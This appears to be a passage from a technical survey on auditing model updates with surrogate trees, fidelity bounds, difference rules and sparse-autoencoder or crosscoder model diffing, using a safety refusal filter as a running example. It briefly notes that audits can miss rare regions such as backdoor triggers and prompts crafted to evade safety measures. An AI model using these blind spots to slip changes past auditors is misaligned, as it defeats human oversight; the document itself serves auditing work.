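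Burger measured this effect on a small neural network with two input features. Burger chose 50 points near the boundary between the network's two classes and fitted a local surrogate around each, using inputs scattered widely around the point. The surrogates' average squared error was 0.054 over all the test inputs but 0.109 on those closest to the point, which the surrogate was supposed to explain. Only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close, so they hardly affected the average.

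One remedy is to compare the surrogate with something trivial. Burger defines the skill of a surrogate g for a model f as

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f),

where D is the error and r is a reference predictor, such as one that always gives the same output. A perfect surrogate has a skill of 1, and one that is no better than the reference has a skill of 0. For answer-or-refuse outputs, D can simply be the error rate. If the reference is "always answer", the always-answer tree has a skill of 0 both before and after the intervention. The two trees from the previous section that each missed half the refusals had a fidelity of 99.5%, but their skill is only 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5.

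Another remedy is to compute fidelity separately for each output. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, mentions this approach for unbalanced data. The always-answer tree agrees with the new filter on 100% of the requests the filter answers and 0% of those it refuses. A safety report would make this failure obvious if it gave the surrogate's fidelity on refusals separately.

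### Sampling from the region that matters

A defender of surrogates can reply that the analyst doesn't have to sample from ordinary traffic. The analyst can deliberately include many hazardous requests in the sample used to fit the surrogates, and report fidelity on those requests. If half the requests in the sample are hazardous, the new filter refuses half the sample, and any reasonably good fitting program will split on the topic.

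The bound then works for hazardous requests alone, as long as all three rates are measured on them. Suppose each tree agrees with its filter on all of 300 randomly drawn hazardous requests. Each tree's error rate on hazardous requests is then below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the trees disagree on 80% of hazardous requests, the filters disagree on between 78% and 82%. Finding 300 hazardous requests in ordinary traffic would require sampling about 6,000 requests.

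Any statement about all traffic requires reweighting the results to match the real mix of requests. A tree that is wrong on 1% of harmless requests and 10% of hazardous ones is wrong on 5.5% of a half-and-half sample, but on only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45% of real traffic, where 5% of requests are hazardous. Reporting the error rates for harmless and hazardous requests separately avoids the confusion.

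This reply is sound when the analyst knows which requests to check. Suppose the intervention also makes the filter refuse nurses' questions about drug doses, which are 0.5% of traffic and which nobody counts as hazardous. The trees can be perfect on hazardous requests and still miss this side effect. If the new tree made no other errors, its fidelity on all traffic would be 99.5%, so a high overall score wouldn't rule out the problem either.

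In 1,000 random requests, the tree would be wrong about roughly five, all of them about drug doses. An analyst could notice this pattern by reading the errors, but not by only counting them. Reading them takes little effort and is probably the best protection against a side effect of this size. If a region makes up only one request in 100,000, an analyst needs about 300,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of drawing even one from it. Random sampling may never produce a request that contains a backdoor's trigger.

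An analyst who can run both versions of the model can also search for inputs on which their outputs differ. The analyst doesn't have to guess where the behavior changed, but the inputs tested must include some from that region.

### How faithful current surrogates are

Mairhöfer and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of surrogates for random forests, testing 12 methods on 67 benchmark datasets with forests of 500 trees. On 23 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes, the model-based tree method SLIM matched the forest's predictions most closely.

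For the 39 classification datasets, they ranked the methods by how often each disagreed with the forest:

| Method | How it works | Average rank | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| inTrees | extracts if-then rules from the forest's own trees | best | the 13 smallest datasets and the 13 with the most features |
| CTree | uses statistical tests to choose splits | second | the 13 datasets with the fewest features |
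| OC-CART | grows an ordinary greedy tree on the forest's outputs | third | the 13 largest datasets |

These ranks help in choosing a method, but they cannot be used in the fidelity bound, because even the best of the 12 methods may disagree with the forest on many inputs. An analyst still has to measure fidelity for the model at hand. The comparison also provides little evidence about rare behavior, because of the 10% minimum for each leaf and because the researchers merged outcome classes that covered less than 20% of a dataset's records.

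One of their simulations shows a different weakness of fidelity scores. The task was to identify a digit from the seven segments of a faulty display, each wrong 10% of the time, and 17 irrelevant features. The tree that agreed best with the forest was fitted to the true digits, without using the forest's outputs. A surrogate can therefore score well partly because it and the target model learned the same task from the same data.

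That kind of agreement may not hold after a safety intervention, which often deliberately makes a model depart from its original training data. A tree fitted to the true outcomes would be a demanding reference predictor for Burger's skill score, because a surrogate could beat it only by capturing something specific to the model.

Published fidelity figures for numerical outputs can make surrogates look more faithful than they are. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 models that predict patients' risks, without seeing inside them, and wrote a surrogate for each. Its surrogates were more faithful than a human analyst's for 28 of the 32. They were least faithful for neural networks, where they still reproduced 92.3% of the variance in the models' outputs on average (R² of 0.923).

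The triangle inequality also holds for the root-mean-square difference between two sets of numerical outputs. A surrogate with an R² of 0.923 has a root-mean-square error of √0.077, or 0.28 standard deviations of the model's output. If an update leaves the spread of outputs about the same, two such surrogates, one fitted before the update and one after, would have to differ by more than 0.55 standard deviations to prove that the model changed at all.

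The clinical surrogates had an average absolute error of 0.126 in log-odds, the scale on which the models calculate risk. Because the errors of two surrogates can add up, comparing a pair could prove a change only if it averaged more than 0.252. For a patient with a 50% risk, that is about six percentage points, which a doctor might well consider important.

A surrogate can closely match a model's outputs while responding to different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one by comparing how well pairs of models agree in their predictions and in which words influence those predictions. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the agreement score was 0.72 for predictions and 0.17 for influential words. Agreement was higher for predictions than for influential words in 360 of 385 comparisons. These surrogates are large models,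 so the figures don't apply to trees.

### Fidelity on unfamiliar inputs

Users of a deployed model will send it inputs unlike those in any test sample, and some will write unusual prompts to get around a safety measure. A surrogate's fidelity can fall sharply on such inputs. If an attack raises the share of hazardous requests from 5% to 50%, the always-answer tree's fidelity to the new filter falls from 95% to 50%, although neither the tree nor the filter has changed.

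Researchers in domain adaptation, the study of how models trained on one kind of data perform on another, have worked out how much the disagreement rate between two models can change when the inputs change. *Domain Adaptation* (2009) uses the triangle inequality to derive error bounds from a "discrepancy distance" between two input distributions. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a related measure, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in how often any two models from some class disagree. Fidelity is one minus the rate at which the surrogate and its target disagree, so it can't change by more than this measure if the class contains both models. For a target as flexible as a large neural network, the class has to be so broad that this limit may be close to 100%, which is too loose to be useful.

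In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed this loss of fidelity in small language models. They simplified part of each model's attention mechanism, which determines which earlier tokens the model uses, rather than fitting trees to the outputs. They then checked how often the simplified version made the same prediction as the original.

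The first task they gave a model was to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They trained the model, which had two layers, on 200,000 sequences, then simplified it by reducing the vectors that control its second attention layer from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave a different answer. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

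A different simplification, in which Friedman and colleagues forced the model to attend only to the highest-scoring token, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified model closely matched the original on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original at nesting depths beyond those in training. So a surrogate that matches the model on one kind of unfamiliar input may not match it on another.

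They then trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, caused the largest drop in agreement with the original model. For words that had already appeared in the function, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of characters in Java and as few as 61% in the unseen languages. These figures include only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement did not visibly drop on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, or on one of two further tests with a simple command language.

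Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data used to construct it, and drops weaker ones that matter mainly on unfamiliar inputs. Surrogate trees should behave similarly, because the fitting program adds splits to improve the match on the sampled inputs. For example, if no sampled request is in Welsh, the tree will not split on language, even if the filter answers every hazardous request in Welsh.

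More recent work ties the loss to the size of the shift. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, two tools that describe a language model's internal activations as combinations of learned directions. They define a "faithfulness gap" as the distance between the main directions in the tool and the main directions in the model's activations on the new inputs. For a tool that perfectly fits the familiar inputs, they prove that

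gap ≤ (2/γ) × size of the shift.

The shift is the change in a matrix of average products of the activations, and γ measures how clearly the main directions stand out from the rest on familiar inputs. The result is an upper limit on the gap, so a large shift allows a large gap but doesn't always cause one. In a small network where the shift could be increased gradually, both the gap and the error in reconstructing the activations grew steadily with it.

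They also measured the gap in two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. For transcoders, the gap on web text written after the models' training was only 1.05 and 1.13 times the gap on familiar text. It was 1.35 to 1.69 times as large on financial filings and on prompts designed to induce false statements. For sparse autoencoders, the gap was already close to its maximum on familiar text and grew by at most 12%.

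The gap is only a partial measure of faithfulness. Lim and colleagues rotated a GPT-2 transcoder's directions to match the new inputs, which closed the gap completely. But the rotation also lowered, from 0.74 to 0.44, a score for how much the model's output depends on the transcoder's top-ranked features. When they also refitted the directions to the new activations, the score rose to 0.96, but some of the gap returned.

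An analyst can measure a surrogate tree's fidelity on new inputs directly instead of estimating it from the size of the shift. This needs no human labels, because the target model supplies the outputs, but it does need both versions of the model. If the developer has deleted the old version and kept only a file of its outputs, the analyst can't measure the old surrogate's fidelity or apply the bound on inputs outside that file.

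## Fitting one explanation to the difference between two models

An analyst who has both versions of a model can explain the difference between them directly. Let D(x) be 1 if the two versions give different outputs for input x, and 0 otherwise. Statistical tests that only detect a change can show whether D is ever 1, or how often, but not for which inputs. A difference rule is a set of conditions, such as "hazardous topic and no request for instructions", that predicts which inputs those are.

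Precision and recall measure how good a set of difference rules is. Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the rules that the two models disagree on. Recall is the share of all disagreements that the rules cover. Rules that picked inputs at random would have a precision equal to the disagreement rate, so a precision of 0.5 is far better than chance if the models disagree on 3% of inputs, but no better than chance if they disagree on half.

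### Three designs

Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, compare three ways to get difference rules from decision trees.

The first is to fit a separate surrogate to each model and then compare the two, as in an ordinary surrogate diff. The path-by-path check for equivalent trees gives one rule for each pair of paths that end in different outputs, provided the same input could follow both. Two trees of depth six can have 64 leaves each, so there can be thousands of pairs to check.

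The direct design labels each input "same" or "different" and fits one tree to those labels. Each leaf marked "different" gives a rule. For the original filter and its safer successor, the tree would split on topic and then on instructions, and its only rule would be "hazardous, no instructions". Two labels don't show whether the change was from answering to refusing or the reverse, but a separate label for each direction would. A harder problem is that "different" is usually the rarer label. If unchanged inputs outnumber changed ones in every region a small tree can isolate, every leaf is marked "same" and there are no rules.

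Haldar and colleagues also object that a direct tree doesn't show where in their decision logic the two models diverge. They compared two decision trees trained to detect forged banknotes, both of which ranked the feature skewness second in importance. The direct tree didn't use skewness at all. This omission would matter to someone who wants to update their understanding of the whole model, but not to someone who only wants to know which banknotes the models classify differently.

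The Joint Surrogate Tree grows surrogates of both models together. The surrogates share splits for as long as possible and separate only where the models require different ones.

### How a joint tree grows

1. Run both models on the same sample of inputs, so that each input has two labels.
2. For every candidate split s, compute H₁(s), the impurity that remains in the first model's outputs after the split, and H₂(s), the same for the second model. The best common split minimizes H₁(s) + H₂(s), and this minimum is the joint impurity.
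3. Find the best split for each model alone. If min H₁ + min H₂ ≤ α × joint impurity, let the surrogates diverge here. Otherwise, make the common split and repeat from step 2 in both branches.
4. Below a point of divergence, grow an ordinary tree for each model. These trees never share a split again.
5. Stop at the depth limit or when the outputs in a leaf all agree.
6. Below each point of divergence, pair the leaves that have different outputs and whose conditions can hold together. Each pair defines a difference region.

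Choosing each model's split separately can't leave more impurity than making both models share one. The condition in step 3 therefore always holds when α is 1, and the result is two separate surrogates. A lower α favors shared splits.

We can apply this to the two filters, with α at 0.9 and 5.2% of requests asking for instructions. Splitting on "hazardous topic" leaves an impurity of 0.016 in the old filter's outputs and none in the new one's, for a total of 0.016. Splitting on "asks for instructions" leaves 0.016 and 0.093, for a total of 0.109. "Hazardous topic" is therefore the best common split. The trees share it because it is also the best split for each filter alone, so diverging would not reduce the impurity. Among hazardous requests, the new filter refuses everything, and the old one needs one more split to remove all impurity. The condition for diverging now holds, since both sides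 are zero, so the old filter's tree splits on "asks for instructions" and the new filter's tree ends in a "refuse" leaf. Only one pair of leaves has different outputs, and it gives the rule "hazardous, no instructions".

In their experiments, Haldar and colleagues use a simpler condition: the trees diverge as soon as a single split could make either model's outputs pure. The filters' trees diverge at the very top, because "hazardous topic" alone separates the new filter's refusals from its answers, so the joint tree is just the two separate trees. With more complicated models, one split is seldom enough, so the simpler condition strongly favors shared splits.

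In the diabetes example, separate surrogates of a logistic regression and a random forest first split on blood glucose at 133.5 and 129.5, respectively. A reader would have to work out whether this gap matters and how it affects the splits below it. The joint tree starts with a threshold of 127.5 for both models and reaches nine difference rules at seven points of divergence. But it also removes a difference that might have been real. If the models did treat patients between 129.5 and 133.5 differently, a later split would have to show it, because the shared first split would not.

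An optional refinement step makes the rules more precise. It further splits only the leaves that are part of a difference region and where the model's outputs are mixed, then recomputes the regions. On average, one round raised precision by about 11% and lowered recall by about 15%, in relative terms. The number of rules rose from 21 to 29, compared with 41 when the whole tree grew one level deeper.

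### Twenty-six pairs of models

Haldar and colleagues tested the designs on 13 public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a range of models and picked the two pairs with the largest and smallest gaps in accuracy, which gave 26 pairs in total. They limited all trees to a depth of six and repeated each comparison on five random splits of the data.

Models with similar accuracy often behaved very differently. Two models that graded red wines had accuracies of 51.9% and 52.1%, but they disagreed on 52% of the wines.

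On average, separate surrogates needed 337 rules to describe the difference between two models, and joint trees needed 21. For one pair of models of eye-movement data, the figures were 1,054 and 36. A thousand rules are too many to read, so this is a strong practical argument for the joint tree. Precision was about the same for both designs, but recall was about 23% lower for the joint trees in relative terms. Separate surrogates had higher recall in 22 of the 26 pairs.

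The joint tree's advantage over the direct tree is less clear. On the nine datasets with two classes, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 90% higher on average, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of it came from pairs where the direct tree scored close to zero. On home-equity credit data, for instance, the joint tree scored 0.19 and the direct tree 0.03. In a larger set of 90 pairs, the joint tree had the higher score in 62, though many of those pairs shared a model and so were not independent. The direct tree also used fewer rules, averaging 10.5 compared with 16 for the joint tree. It tended to do better where the models disagreed on about half of all inputs, and worse where disagreement was rare. Most safety interventions change a small share of outputs, which favors the joint tree.

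### When the rules point to the wrong inputs

Precision varied widely between pairs. The table shows eight pairs, with the combined error rate of each pair's two separate surrogates, which is the quantity in the fidelity bound.

| Data and models | Models disagree on | Surrogates' error rates add up to | Precision, separate | Precision, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income: neural network, boosted trees | 20% | 3% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
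| Mushrooms: nearest neighbors, naive Bayes | about 4% | 1% | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Tic-tac-toe: logistic regression, naive Bayes | 34% | 19% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Eye movements: random forest, naive Bayes | 56% | 57% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Banknotes: logistic regression, decision tree | about 3% | 4% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Red wine: random forest, nearest neighbors | 37% | 75% | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Adult income: neural network, decision tree | 8% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.46 |
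| Waveform: neural network, random forest | 11% | 38% | 0.17 | 0.10 |

On Waveform, a set of simulated signals, the joint tree's rules were no better than chance. The models disagreed on 11% of inputs overall and on 10% of those the rules covered. The separate surrogates did slightly better but were more misleading, because someone who compared the two trees would have seen a large change, mostly in the wrong places. Their precision and recall imply that the two surrogates disagreed on about 21% of inputs, nearly twice as many as the models did, and that only about 3.5% of inputs were ones where the two surrogates disagreed and so did the two models.

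The small size of the difference does not by itself explain low precision. All four pairs in the main comparison that disagreed on 11% of inputs or fewer did have a precision below 0.5. But the mushroom models disagreed on only about 4%, and the rules from separate surrogates were right 94% of the time. The red wine models in the table disagreed on 37%, and the rules were right less than half the time.

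What matters more is how the surrogates' errors compare with the difference. By the same reasoning as in the fidelity bound, inputs on which only the surrogates disagree can make up at most e₀ + e₁ of all inputs. If the surrogates disagree on a share q of all inputs, then

precision ≥ 1 − (e₀ + e₁)/q.

For the first Adult pair, q was about 18% and the errors added up to 3%, which guarantees a precision of at least 0.83. For Waveform, the errors exceeded q, so there is no guarantee. Across the 16 pairs in the main comparison, the precision of separate surrogates had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the disagreement rate and −0.88 with the combined error rate divided by the disagreement rate. Small differences between models lead to poor precision mainly because the surrogates' errors are then large relative to the difference.

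The high score on Adult is also partly due to the pair of models being easy to compare. The neural network's accuracy was 74.5%, and 74.7% of the people in the data belong to the larger class, so the network probably predicted that class for nearly everyone. A small tree copied the network with a fidelity above 99.99%. The rules then only had to describe the people whom the other model put in the smaller class, which amounts to explaining that model alone.

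On Waveform, Haldar and colleagues also fitted boosted trees, which are far more flexible but not readable, to the same/different labels. Precision rose only to 0.25, with a recall of 0.03, so the tree format was not the only obstacle. When two models disagree in scattered places near their decision boundaries, there may be no short description of where they differ.

### Rules for an updated model

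None of the 26 pairs was an old and a new version of one model. To get closer to that case, Haldar and colleagues trained a model, picked a random rule, flipped some of the training labels that the rule covered, and trained a second model on the altered data. They then looked for the planted rule among the difference rules. They found it more often when they flipped more labels, and more often with the joint tree than with separate surrogates, which tended to break one region into many small ones. Their standard for a recovery was lenient, requiring a similarity of only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The planted rule describes how the training data changed, and the second model's outputs may also have changed outside the region that the rule covers.

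In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) use a program called DeltaXplainer to fit one explanation to the difference between a model before and after retraining.

1. Pool the training inputs of the old and new models.
2. Label each input by whether the models disagree on it.
3. Fit a decision tree to the labels. The only setting is the minimum number of samples in a leaf.
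4. Turn each "different" leaf into a rule, and merge repeated conditions on one feature into an interval.

Step 1 would be safer with inputs that neither model has seen. Models often reproduce the examples they learned from, so their disagreements on training inputs may not be typical.

Rida and colleagues trained one random forest on the first part of a dataset and another on the whole dataset, after altering the second part in one of three ways. The table gives results for forests trained on electricity-price data with no minimum leaf size. The disagreement rates can be calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall.

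| Alteration | Models disagree on | Precision | Recall | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added | about 6% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 62 |
| Feature values shuffled | about 45% | 0.55 | 0.51 | 550 |
| Fixed amount added to some features | about 10% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 45 |

The method works well when the change is abrupt and concentrated in one region. Requiring each leaf to contain at least 1% of the samples reduced the number of rules for the fixed shift from 45 to between seven and eight, with almost no loss of precision or recall. In one set of synthetic loan applications, a single rule captured the shift perfectly.

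Rida and colleagues report that small and sparse changes are much harder to capture, and they count both noise and shuffling as such changes. These seem to be different problems, judging by how often the models disagreed. After shuffling, the models disagreed on almost half of all inputs, so 550 rules with a precision of 0.55 were barely better than chance. After the noise, a precision of 0.39 was more than six times the chance level, but the rules missed most of the changes.

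As with ordinary surrogates, a minimum leaf size can hide a change completely. With noise and a minimum of 10%, DeltaXplainer found no change, although the models disagreed on about 6% of inputs. In the noisy version of the loan data, it also found none at a minimum of 1%. A tree can be highly accurate and still miss most of the change. With no minimum, the tree for the noisy loan data was 99% accurate but covered only 12% of the real disagreements.

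Reading the rules can also show that some real differences between the models affect only unrealistic inputs. In one set of four rules for the loan data, after a shift in age, salary and education, one rule concerned applicants older than 109 and another concerned applicants older than 129. The models did differ on these inputs, but no real applicants are that old.

### A bias-mitigation method and its side effect

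Haldar and colleagues also tried the joint tree on a bias-mitigation method, which is close to a safety intervention. They trained a model on synthetic data, based on a real advertising campaign, to predict whether a person would respond to an ad, called a conversion. A search for groups with unusually poor predictions identified non-homeowners, for whom the model predicted far more conversions than actually occurred. The predicted conversion rate for everyone else was 0.48 times the rate for non-homeowners.

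To correct this, they applied reject option classification, which changes some of the model's outputs without changing the model itself. For scores near the decision threshold, where the model is least certain, the method gives the favorable output to members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavorable output to members of the advantaged group. The ratio rose from 0.48 to 1.1, close to parity. Balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance, fell slightly from 0.572 to 0.568.

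The mitigation succeeded by these measures, but the joint tree for the models before and after it, which split first on home ownership, showed an unwelcome difference. For some non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, the new model's surrogate predicted a conversion and the old model's did not. The mitigation had apparently raised predictions for part of a group whose predictions were already too high. The ratio can improve while both rates rise, so it could not have shown this. If the rate among non-homeowners did not fall overall, the rate among everyone else must have more than doubled.

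The ratio and the accuracy come from the models' outputs, but the increase comes from the tree. Haldar and colleagues give no precision, recall or fidelity for this tree, and they don't describe testing the rule on new people, so the side effect is unconfirmed. It is worth checking because, inside the band, reject option classification can only take predicted conversions away from the advantaged group, and the band alone therefore can't explain an increase among non-homeowners. The decision threshold may have moved for everyone, the method may have counted some non-homeowners as disadvantaged, or the surrogates may have been wrong.

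Changes in an unexpected direction are not rare after bias mitigation, which makes the finding more plausible. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) compared several mitigation methods on the Adult income data. More than 37% of the changed predictions for one method, and more than 15% for another, did not help bring the rates for men and women closer together. Some of these changes may have been necessary to keep the model accurate. Reject option classification, however, reached parity on this dataset by lowering the rate for men, the advantaged group, as its design would suggest.

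Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. Reject option classification is deterministic, so it changed the predictions of the same 11.2% of people every time. Adversarial debiasing trains a new model alongside a second one, which is trained to predict each person's sex or race from the first model's predictions. It changed the predictions of 11.6% of people on average, but only 4.2% of people had their predictions changed in all ten runs. A difference rule for one of those models may therefore not hold for the next, even with the same method and data. The advertising case doesn't have this problem because the mitigation only edits the outputs of a finished model. For the same reason, the mitigation would be the obvious cause of any increase that a check confirmed.

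### Checking a rule by running both models

To check the advertising rule, the analyst draws new non-homeowners who satisfy all its conditions, runs the models from before and after the mitigation on each, and counts how many predictions changed from "no conversion" to "conversion". If 92 of 100 did, the true share among such people is between about 85% and 96%, with 95% confidence. If almost none did, the rule came from an error in the surrogates.

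An analyst can run this check on any difference rule, because the rule is a prediction about the two models, not about the trees. Once a rule passes, it no longer matters how faithful the surrogates were or whether a refit would have produced the same rule. The refit baseline measures how much difference rules vary when nothing has changed, but a rule that describes noise will fail on new inputs anyway. Other rules may describe the same change equally well, so passing the check doesn't show that the new model relies on the rule's features.

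The inputs have to be new and representative, as they do for measuring fidelity. If a rule covers 1% of real traffic, collecting 100 suitable inputs takes about 10,000 random ones. Generating them artificially is easier but can produce unrealistic inputs, such as applicants aged 130. If outputs vary from run to run, the analyst should measure how often the old version's outputs differ on repeated runs of the same input, and subtract that rate from the rate of difference between the two versions.

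Each rule needs its own check, because an average precision of 0.5 could mean that every rule is right half the time or that half the rules are always right and the rest always wrong. Checking about 20 rules on 100 inputs each takes about 2,000 inputs, with two runs per input. Checking the 337 rules of an average pair of separate surrogates the same way takes nearly 34,000 inputs.

Checking the rules can't reveal what they leave out. For that, the analyst has to sample inputs that no rule covers. If rule k covers a share cₖ of all inputs and the models disagree on a share pₖ of those, then

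disagreement rate = Σ cₖpₖ + c_rest × p_rest,

where the last term is for the inputs outside every rule, and no two rules overlap. For the two filters, the single rule covers 4% of requests with a precision of 100%, and there is nothing left over. For the joint tree on Waveform, the rules account for about 0.2 of the 11 percentage points. Publishing the unexplained part next to the rules would stop readers from taking a short list for a small change.

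The check works equally well for descriptions that don't come from a tree. In *VERBA* (2025), a language model receives a sample of two models' outputs and describes how their decision boundaries differ. The language model is instructed to give specific ranges of feature values, and an analyst can draw inputs from those ranges just as from a tree's leaves. Without the ranges, the description would be much harder to test.

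### Designing an update that is easy to describe

Developers can also choose an intervention whose effects have a short description. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, do this for fairness. They point out that explanations fitted after the fact often have little connection to the real data, and build the explanation into the update instead. Their method, COMMOD, multiplies the old model's score by a factor r(x):

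new probability = σ(r(x) × old score).

The old score is the log-odds of a positive prediction, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The prediction flips exactly when r(x) is negative. Because r is a linear function of the features, all the people whose predictions flip are on one side of a linear boundary. The difference between the models is therefore known exactly, without a surrogate. Penalties during training keep r close to 1, so that few predictions change, and keep it to a small number of features.

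On the COMPAS data, COMMOD changed 8% of predictions. The ratio of the lower racial group positive rate to the higher one rose from 60% to 78%, and accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. To test how easily the changes could be described, Di Gennaro and colleagues fitted small direct trees to the flipped predictions. At every depth they tried, the trees identified COMMOD's changes better than those of two other methods with similar fairness and accuracy. How well a difference tree works therefore depends partly on the method used to change the model, and a developer who expects to explain an update can consider this when choosing a method.

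This approach and all the trees above need features that people can understand, which is why Haldar and colleagues leave images and language as an open problem. A rule about the 900th pixel or the 40th token would be easy to check but uninformative. For language models, such features might come from crosscoders, which learn a common set of features from the internal activations of two models.

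## Comparing language models through learned features

Free text has no ready-made features for a tree to split on. The same token position can hold part of a recipe in one request and part of a line of code in another, and two requests with the same meaning may share hardly any tokens.

A developer can create features like those in the filter example by having people or another language model answer a list of yes/no questions about each request. But the trees can only describe changes in terms of those questions. If an update made the chatbot answer hazardous requests written in verse, and none of the questions was about verse, then verse would not appear in any rule.

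Researchers therefore often take features from inside the model instead. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called the activations. On the usual view, a concept such as "this request is dangerous" corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A model has many more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them:

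z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h contains the activations for one token, and z is a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each position in z is a learned feature (also called a latent), and its value measures how active the feature is on that token. The matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction. The function σ sets most entries to zero or close to it, and training adjusts the other parameters so that ĥ comes close to h with only a few active features. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which each feature is most active and gives the feature a name.

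An SAE imitates a model's internal activations, whereas a surrogate tree imitates the model's outputs. An SAE's usual score is the share of the variance in the activations that it reproduces, which is not fidelity in the sense used so far. Unlike a same-seed difference between two trees, a same-seed difference between two SAEs proves only that some activation changed. Almost any fine-tuning changes activations, but the outputs could still be identical. To connect a learned feature to behavior, researchers usually steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs, and check whether the output changes as the feature's name suggests.

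### Two sets of features for one model

SAEs, like distilled trees, vary from one refit to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity between partners. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

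SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. If a developer trained one such SAE before a safety intervention and another after it, about 70% of the features would have no close counterpart even if the intervention hadn't changed the model.

The share was 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on a smaller model, Pythia 160M. Training more SAEs reduced the proportion of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a feature that is easy to name may still be missing from the next training run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

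In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined what the unmatched features contribute. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They found that 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. These figures look better than those for Llama, but the model and the SAEs were smaller, and the matching used only the decoder.

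The unstable features contributed little to the SAE's reconstruction of activations or to GPT-2's next-token predictions made from it. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen features and measured how much the reconstruction and the predictions worsened. Switching off stable features did far more damage, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

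The individual features did not reappear, but the main directions of the unstable features in one SAE also accounted for most of the variation among the unstable features in another, so the two sets covered much the same space. For example, in three dimensions, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the whole space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of the features would count as matched. As with two equivalent trees, the differences would mostly reflect an arbitrary choice of representation.

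Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known concepts lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared with nearly every seed, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They caution that this shows one way instability can arise and may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

Analysts who use these results to compare models should still be careful about rare behavior. Unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, so removing them can hardly change an average over ordinary text. But one of them could be a feature for a rare, dangerous request.

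More training reduced the share of unstable features only at first, and the share leveled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. A feature can also have a plausible description without being stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, most features failed to reappear, but their automatic descriptions could still score well. Instability did fall when features from several SAEs were pooled and only those most likely to reappear were kept. After brief further training, the new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and reproduced the activations about as well.

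### One set of features for two models

A crosscoder learns a single set of features for both models, which avoids having to match two separate sets. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note they describe as preliminary. Comparing the internals of two models this way is called model diffing.

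A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one strength fⱼ for each feature j. It then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate set of directions:

ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ dⱼ_base + b_base, ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + b_chat.

The labels "base" and "chat" come from the usual application, which compares a base model, trained only to predict text, with the chatbot that developers made from it by fine-tuning. If a feature is useful for reconstructing only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero length. The relative norm difference measures this:

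Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

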